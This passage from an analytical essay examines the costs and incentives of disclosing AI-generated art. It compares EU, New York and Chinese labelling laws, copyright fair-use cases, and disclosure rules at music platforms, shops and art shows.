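Better detection moves Anna down the table, though not far if it depends on ordinary viewers, since the median reader in the picture test got only 60% right. Platforms may detect AI work more reliably. The streaming service Deezer, where AI tracks make up nearly half of daily uploads, already labels AI-generated music, according to NL Times' *Majority in Netherlands want labels for AI-generated music* (2026). It also works with BumaStemra, which manages copyright for Dutch songwriters and publishers and contacts the people who submitted suspicious songs.

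However, detection deters concealment only if sellers who are caught lose more than those who disclose. Suppose the platform catches 90% of unlabelled prints and adds the missing label, which costs Anna the usual $20. Concealment then costs her $18 on average, which is less than disclosure. An extra penalty of just over $2 would make concealment cost more. If the platform caught only 10%, the extra penalty would have to exceed $180.

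The Chinese commission community imposes penalties of roughly this size through the duidu, a bet in which an accused artist draws live and each side typically stakes two or three times the price of a commission. An artist who charges $100 and has a 10% chance of losing such a bet should expect concealment to cost $20 to $30, at least as much as disclosure costs Anna. Laws that require labels can add fines.

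When people heavily penalize artists for hiding AI use, an artist who works entirely by hand can lose customers too if wrongly accused, because customers act on what they believe. A press release for Use.AI from Cooperative Agency reports that 34% of respondents would be less inclined to support creators whom they suspected of hiding AI use. This figure needs caution because the survey has the same sponsor as the one on concealment.

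The loss also depends on the seller. A well-known illustrator could lose years of goodwill, while an anonymous print shop can reopen under another name. The sellers with the most to gain from hiding AI use may therefore be the ones buyers know least about. Anna might also disclose because she couldn't afford to lose $100 at once, or because she thinks her customers ought to know.

Another approach is to reduce how much sellers lose by being honest. Horton and colleagues found that people valued art made by a human working with AI less than human-made art but more than art made by AI alone. If Anna had drawn the knight herself and used AI only for the background, a label that said so might cost her $8 instead of $20. Concealment costs her $10 on average, so she would now be better off disclosing, even with no change in detection or penalties. A vague "made with AI" label would lose this advantage.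 But someone who only typed a prompt could copy the more specific wording, so buyers would need some evidence, such as sketches.

Platforms could label human work instead. Spotify has introduced a green checkmark for verified human artists, according to NL Times. If buyers came to expect such a mark, they would be more suspicious of a picture without one, and Anna would gain less from saying nothing. She would have to claim the mark falsely to pass as a painter, which is harder to excuse than silence. Human artists could also gain from being compared with AI. In one of the experiments with gallery paintings, people rated a painting labelled as human-made more highly if they had just seen one labelled as AI-made.

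Labeling only AI work could make hiding AI use more valuable to the sellers who still do it. If most honest sellers used labels, buyers might reasonably assume that anything without one came from a person.

Even a perfect label only helps people who notice it and care enough to act. In the Dutch survey, 44% said they often listen to music without knowing the singer or the title, so they could easily miss a label. In the Russian poll, 63% wouldn't pay more for work made entirely by people. The drop in price after disclosure may therefore come mostly from a minority of buyers, and a seller who can find other customers could lose little money by disclosing AI use.

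### Freelancers who don't know what the client wants

Anna can at least guess how an average buyer will react, but a freelance illustrator deals with one client at a time, and clients differ widely. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of AI disclosure in freelance work, reports that some clients strictly ban AI, while others overestimate it and make unrealistic demands because they assume freelancers will use it. In Jiang and colleagues' survey of professional artists, clients and superiors were split roughly evenly between discouraging AI, encouraging it and doing neither.

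Suppose disclosure would cost the illustrator $60 with a client who objects to AI and nothing with the other two kinds of client. Her average cost would be $20, the same as Anna's, but no single client would cost her that amount. If she asks before starting, she can use AI for the clients who accept it and draw by hand for the one who objects, losing only the time AI would have saved. If she tells the objecting client only after finishing, she may lose the whole fee. The policy in the study's title is therefore tempting mainly to people who have already done the work.

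Disclosing AI use can put an artist at a disadvantage even when the client likes AI. One Chinese digital painter's clients asked for more revisions because they knew the work was quick, and another client might ask for a discount. A freelancer may keep quiet about AI to protect her rate, without intending to pass the picture off as handmade. The client may still feel cheated, particularly if they agreed on an hourly fee.

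Employees seem to have similar worries. An analysis in *Harvard Business Review*, cited by The Next Web, concluded that employees hide AI use mainly because they fear professional consequences, not because they don't know what others expect. If the same is true of freelancers, making disclosure safe will encourage it more than reminding them to be honest. According to the freelance study, it is largely unknown when disclosure builds a client's trust and when it damages it, so advice to freelancers has to be tentative. Clients could make the decision easier by stating in the brief which uses of AI are welcome and whether they affect the fee.

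## Laws and platform rules for personal and commercial use

The laws in force in December 2026 only partly match the view that AI art is harmless in private but objectionable for sale. New York regulates adverts, China regulates almost anything people publish online, and the European Union mostly regulates professionals whose pictures could be mistaken for real ones.

| Law | Who has to tell the audience | When the duty applies | Whether unpaid use is exempt |
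|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations, and individuals acting professionally | They use AI to make an image, recording or video that could pass for real | Yes for individuals acting personally, no for organisations |
| New York General Business Law, section 396-b | Businesses that sell goods or services | Their advert contains an AI-made human performer | Yes |
| China's labelling measures | Anyone | They publish AI-generated content online | No |

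### Professional use in the European Union

The AI Act divides disclosure duties between the companies that supply AI generators and the people who use them. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 50*, suppliers must add a software-readable mark to the images, audio, video and text their systems generate. Users must disclose the use of AI only if they make a deepfake, or publish AI-written text on a matter of public interest without a proper human check. A publisher can therefore sell an AI-written fantasy novel without telling readers that AI wrote it.

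Private users don't have to label anything. Article 3(4) leaves them out of the definition of a "deployer", the Act's term for a user with legal duties, and Article 2(10) exempts individuals whose activity is "purely personal" and non-professional. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat an activity as professional if it regularly brings someone an economic benefit or is otherwise part of a business, trade or freelance job. Anna is probably still a private user if she sells one print of her knight, but she isn't if she sells prints every month. The Commission sets no number of sales, so a hobbyist who sells three prints a year can't be sure whether they count as a private user.

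The exemption doesn't depend strictly on profit, because a freelancer who loses money on a job is still a professional. It covers only individuals, so a charity can't use it, and the charity's duties apply when a volunteer makes a picture on its behalf.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* counts someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media as a private user. Article 50 therefore allows a hobbyist to show a fake photograph without a label, even to a million strangers, though laws on privacy, defamation or fraud may still apply.

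The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission thinks the subject needn't exist as long as it plausibly could, so a photorealistic portrait of an invented knight might count, but a picture of the same knight flying without wings wouldn't. The audience's expectations also matter. The Commission doesn't regard fictitious castles in video games as deepfakes, presumably because players know that nobody filmed them.

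It is less clear whether a generated picture that looks like an oil painting is a deepfake. Nobody would take it for a photograph, but the Commission says a deepfake can resemble an artwork, and it counts how something was made as part of its authenticity. A print that buyers would take for a human painter's work could therefore arguably be a deepfake. The Commission gives no such example for pictures, though it treats AI music in the style of existing artists as a creative deepfake. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

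Artists who use AI professionally face lighter disclosure rules. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, they must still disclose it, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) allows a gallery to put the notice in an exhibition leaflet or on the entrance ticket, and a website to put it beside the picture. Other deepfakes need a visible "AI" label that is on the picture or appears to viewers to be on it.

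Adverts seldom get this lighter treatment, because the Commission excludes content that is recognisably just commercial or informative. It accepts that some adverts are evidently creative, and it doesn't count an advert in which mice argue about cheese as a deepfake. But the photorealistic knight might need a label across the picture in an insurance advert, but only a line in the leaflet at an exhibition, even if the print is for sale. The Act is therefore stricter about AI in advertising than in art, whereas Lee and colleagues' participants thought AI was more appropriate for adverts. These positions don't necessarily conflict, because an advert can be a suitable use of AI and still mislead people.

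The code also provides free icons that distinguish "generated" from "modified" pictures. In user tests, people noticed and understood the icons better with such a word. The code encourages users to say what AI changed, such as a face, which would help an illustrator who drew most of a picture herself. Signing the code is voluntary, and about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission. People who don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they meet them.

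Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change the labelling duties, but it gave suppliers of older generators until December 2 to add the hidden marks. That extension has now ended. Nobody has to label deepfakes they made before August.

### Adverts in New York

New York's law comes closest to basing a disclosure duty on commercial use. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) applies to people in the business of dealing in property or services who create an advert for a commercial purpose. They must conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" that they actually know is in the advert. A synthetic performer is a digital figure meant to look like a human performer, but not like any identifiable person.

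The law took effect on June 9, 2026. Audio adverts are exempt, as are adverts that use AI only to translate a human performer's words. A studio can advertise a film or video game without a label if the advert uses the synthetic performer in a way consistent with the work. Newspapers, television stations and other media aren't liable for the adverts they carry.

According to the law firm MSK, the bill's official justification was that people find it harder to tell fact from fiction when they don't know that content isn't real. However, the duty to disclose applies even if an advert deceives no one. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out that the presence of a synthetic performer is enough. The rule therefore covers both an AI-made patient who praises a pill and an AI-made commuter in the background of a humorous advert.

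Public opinion partly supports New York's law. Nearly everyone in YouGov's British poll wanted companies to disclose AI-generated actors, which is roughly what the law requires. But people accepted such actors far more readily in jokes than in health claims, and a single rule for all adverts doesn't reflect that difference. The exemption for films fits public opinion even less well. Of the uses of AI in film that Americans judged, they liked replacing all the actors with AI characters least, yet a studio that does this can advertise the film without a label.

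Governor Kathy Hochul gave another reason for the law, saying that disclosure "respects our creative workforce" (News 12 New York, 2026). A label may discourage a company from replacing actors if the company expects customers to object, but it doesn't help actors if the company replaces them anyway and adds the label.

Hochul signed a second law at the same time, which requires consent from heirs or executors to use a dead person's likeness, according to TheWrap's *NY Governor Signs AI Protection Bills Requiring Ad Transparency*. It is mainly about permission, which probably mattered in the American film poll too. New York was the only state with a disclosure law for synthetic performers this summer, though California was considering one, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties*.

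### Publishing online in China

In China, the rules depend mainly on whether someone publishes the work. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on September 1, 2025. Article 10 requires people who publish AI-generated content through an online platform to declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. Hobbyists and artists are not exempt, so a fan who posts a generated picture of a favourite character has the same duty as a company posting an advert.

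Suppliers of AI services must store a hidden label in each file's metadata, the descriptive information attached to it, and in many cases must add a visible label too. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the supplier must first explain the user's responsibilities and must keep a record for at least six months. Platforms then check what people upload. If a file has the hidden label, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it might be. If the platform finds only traces of AI, it tells viewers that it suspects the content is AI-generated.

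Yu Yonghe, an official at China's internet regulator, writes in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* that platforms have no general duty to detect AI content, because many couldn't afford it. The system relies instead on labels hidden in metadata and on users to disclose AI content honestly. Someone who removes the metadata and doesn't disclose that the content is AI-generated breaks the rules but may well not be caught.

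Yu reports that in the first four months, major AI services labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, while major social platforms added notices to more than 220 million, or about one for every 680 labelled pieces. People never publish most of what a chatbot writes for them, so the gap doesn't show that they concealed their use of AI. In a survey a month after the rules began, 60% of internet users thought the labels helped them recognise AI content. The secretariat of the committee that issued the technical guidance ran the survey, so it had some interest in a good result.

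The rules also don't cover the kind of commissions that led Chinese anime fans to make artists draw live. An artist who sends a finished portrait straight to the buyer hasn't published it, so Article 10 doesn't seem to require a declaration, even though these buyers care whether a person drew it.

### Copyright and the developer's purpose

Commercial purpose matters more directly in copyright law, but usually the purpose in question is the developer's rather than Anna's.

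American judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use: its purpose, the kind of work copied, how much was taken, and the effect on the work's market. The first factor includes whether the use is commercial or for non-profit education. A commercial purpose counts against the copier but doesn't decide the case. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a rap group's commercial parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair, and that commercial purpose matters less the more a new work transforms the old one. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Court said the issue is whether someone profits from a work without paying the usual price. On that reasoning, avoiding a fee can count against the copier even if the copy earns no money.

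A later case concerned Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which was based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Andy Warhol Foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine for $10,000. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith, because the licence was commercial and the portrait served much the same purpose as her photograph. The Court gave no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make, display or sell the original works. The judges assessed a particular use of the picture rather than the picture itself, as people do when they rank uses of AI art.

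Commercial developers can win under these rules, although the developer of the legal search tool lost its appeal. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books when they trained language models, though the judge in Anthropic's case did not excuse its library of pirated copies.

Whether Anna hangs the knight in her bedroom or sells prints of it doesn't affect whether the developer's training was commercial. Her own purpose matters if her picture copies something that copyright protects. An ordinary red-haired knight probably doesn't, but a recognisable comic-book hero might, and she could then defend a private picture more easily than a print sold on a market stall. Fan fiction writers have avoided selling their stories for the same reason.

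In Europe, the developer's status affects whether artists can refuse to have their work copied. A 2019 EU directive lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy lawfully accessed works to analyse them for scientific research, and artists can't opt out. Companies can also copy works for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has properly objected, for instance with a machine-readable notice. Lawyers still dispute how far these exceptions cover generative AI. The British exception, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, is narrower and covers only non-commercial research.

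Companies can benefit from copying done by a non-profit. In 2024, a Hamburg court ruled that LAION could rely on Germany's research exception when it copied a photographer's picture to build its dataset. LAION gave the dataset away, and the court didn't think it mattered that companies could use it to develop commercial products. It would probably matter to many of the artists in Lovato and colleagues' survey, who didn't want for-profit companies to benefit from training that artists weren't paid for.

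Profit also doesn't affect whether Anna owns the copyright in her picture. American law requires a human author, so if she only typed a short prompt, she probably can't stop a rival from copying her print. An illustrator who repainted the face could at least claim copyright in her own brushwork. This requirement is consistent with the view that human contribution is what matters.

### Music services, shops and art shows

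Companies and event organisers can set stricter terms than a government can, because nobody has a right to appear in their shop or show. Some only require a private declaration of AI use, while others ban it completely.

| Rule | What it covers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Music industry labels (July 2026) | Commercial recordings | Voluntary label |
| Apple Music (August 2026) | Music with a material AI-made part | Compulsory tag, with visible labels on tracks to follow |
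| Spotify (August 2026) | AI artists | Label, and exclusion from recommendations |
| Australia's ARIA charts and awards (2026) | Fully AI-generated recordings | Ban |
| Steam, a game store (January 2024) | Games with AI-generated content | Notice on the game's page |
| Amazon's self-publishing service (September 2023) | Books with AI-generated text or pictures | Declaration to Amazon |
| San Diego Comic-Con's art show (January 2026) | AI art, including partly AI-made art | Ban |

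IFPI, which represents record companies worldwide, announced one label for "AI-Generated" recordings and another for "AI-Assisted" ones in *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026). According to Smithsonian magazine, a song is AI-generated if AI made all or most of its creative elements, including the lead vocals or key instrumental parts, and AI-assisted if people substantially made it but used AI for some of the expression. Musicians who use AI sparingly have reason to welcome the second label because it separates their work from AI-generated songs.

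The scheme covers commercial recordings but not lyrics, artwork or videos, according to Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support — and Hesitation* (2026). A band that put Anna's knight on its album cover would therefore not need a label. In mid-July, no major streaming service had announced plans to adopt the scheme, but two soon introduced their own rules.

Apple had let record labels and distributors tag AI use in music and artwork voluntarily since March. In August it made the tags compulsory and promised to show listeners a label on AI-made tracks later in the year, according to The Next Web's *Apple Music will label AI songs*. Apple requires tags wherever AI created "a material portion of the content" (quoted in Complete Music Update, 2026). Record labels and distributors decide what qualifies, so Apple relies on their honesty, much as China relies on the honesty of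 its users.

Spotify's policy affects income more directly. Carman (2026) reports in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI* that the company announced an "AI Personas" label for AI-created artist profiles. Spotify will also keep AI artists out of its recommendations, according to Barmack (2026) in *Apple Music’s Big AI Test*. They can still upload songs and collect royalties, but they have to attract listeners without Spotify's help. Listeners seem to have little interest in AI music. Barmack reports that fully AI-generated tracks make up about a third of Apple's monthly uploads but less than 0.5% of listening.

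ARIA, the Australian record industry's association, can remove fully AI-generated recordings from its charts and take back a number-one award, according to DW. Artists can challenge a decision with evidence of how they made the recording. IFPI's principles for charts around the world allow AI-assisted recordings if they remain substantially human-made and the AI is lawful and authorised. These conditions cover human contribution and permission for training, but they can't separate commercial from non-commercial music, because practically everything in the charts is for sale.

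Online shops differ in how much they tell buyers about AI-generated content. When Valve, which owns Steam, introduced its AI policy, it required developers to describe their AI-generated content and showed much of that description to customers. Amazon asked authors to declare AI-generated text, pictures and translations, but didn't share their answers with readers. It didn't ask them to declare work that AI had only assisted with.

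San Diego Comic-Con's art show used to let exhibitors display AI-made art if they labelled it and didn't offer it for sale. This was almost the same position as that of P11, who had few qualms about non-profit use. After artists protested in January 2026, the organisers banned AI art from the show entirely. The artists who complained may not be typical, but they objected to AI art even when it was labelled and not for sale.

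### The portrait, use by use

The red-haired knight shows how far the three governments' rules differ. Suppose the portrait could pass for a photograph of a real person.

| Use of the portrait | Label required in the EU? | Label required in New York? | Label required in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept private | No | No | No |
| Used in a game with friends | No | No | No, unless someone posts it publicly |
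| Posted online for free | No, if the poster acts personally | No | Yes |
| Printed in a charity booklet | Yes, if readers could be misled | Probably not | Only if the charity also posts it online |
| Sold as a print | Yes for a regular seller, though a discreet notice may be enough | No, because the print isn't an advert | Yes, on a picture posted to sell it |
| Used in a company's advert | Usually | Yes, if the knight seems to be played by an actor | Yes, if the advert is online |

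All three leave private pictures alone, as most defenders of personal use would want. But the EU and China require the generator's supplier to put a hidden mark in the file, even if the file is never shared. In the European Commission's example, the supplier must mark a deepfake used on a family Christmas card, but the family doesn't have to label it.

The rules differ most on free sharing, where China's rule is closer than the EU's to what P11 and some art forums want. The EU treats a charity more strictly than an individual who posts for free, though neither earns anything. There is too little research on charities to know whether the public would agree with this distinction.

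If the portrait looks like an oil painting instead, China's rules apply in the same way, because they cover AI-generated images of every kind. New York wouldn't require its label, since nobody would mistake a painted figure for an actor. In the EU, the outcome depends on whether a picture that passes for handmade art is a deepfake, which is unsettled. If it isn't, Article 50 won't help the buyers who care most about human contribution. General consumer law should still stop a trader from describing the print as hand-painted, but it is harder to enforce against a trader who doesn't say how the print was made.

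The three laws require only a label from the seller, so they do little for people who object to displacement, unlicensed training or profit itself.

### Whether earning money should create a duty to label

A lawmaker who agreed with P11 could require labels only from people who earn or save money by using AI art. The best argument for this is that a buyer who doesn't know a picture is AI-made pays for something they may not have wanted, whereas someone who sees a free picture loses nothing. Businesses also have listings and accounts that a regulator can inspect. They already have to learn rules about tax and advertising, while a teenager who makes posters for her bedroom shouldn't have to learn rules about labels.

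Free pictures can also deceive people. Someone who posts a realistic picture of a burning hospital as a joke could frighten thousands of people, far more than the one customer disappointed by an unlabelled print of a knight. The EU's exemption for personal use already frees the person posting the joke from having to label it. The hidden mark may allow a platform to warn viewers, but under the AI Act the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve such marks. The largest platforms have separate duties to manage risks.

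It is also hard to tell who is earning money, since free pictures can attract future customers or save someone a fee. The EU's test of a regular economic benefit treats occasional sales quite sensibly, but leaves people with a small sideline unsure whether they meet it.

A labelling duty would be harder for small sellers to meet than for large companies, which can pay a lawyer to decide whether a picture counts as a deepfake. But exempting small sellers would also exempt the anonymous print shops that buyers know least about. The EU applies its rules to small businesses but limits their fines. The maximum is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized businesses it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of up to €30 million, while a print seller with a turnover of €20,000 could face at most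 €600. If honest labels would reduce that seller's profit by €1,000 a year, the seller would still make more money without them, even if a fine were certain.

New York has the opposite problem, because its penalties are fixed at $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. If disclosure would cost a small business $20, the first penalty is enough to deter concealment as long as the chance of getting caught is above 2%. But $1,000 would do little to deter a large advertiser that expects disclosure to cost it $50,000 in sales. Eleven violations would cost it $51,000, so the deterrent depends heavily on whether courts count each advert separately. The law doesn't expressly let customers or actors sue, which probably leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, according to McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*. Because a violation requires actual knowledge,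 a business that buys ready-made pictures also has a reason not to ask where they came from.

The risk of deception seems a better test than profit for a basic duty to label, because it covers both the burning hospital and the misleading advert. Profit could still justify an extra duty. Anyone who publicly posts a realistic AI picture could have to label it, while regular sellers would also have to tell buyers about AI in work that looks handmade. A free portrait in an obviously painted style would need no label, which would disappoint P11 but spare hobbyists trouble. The basic duty would be hard to enforce against millions of people. Yu's figures show that platforms can add labels on a very large scale, but not how many AI pictures were posted without one.
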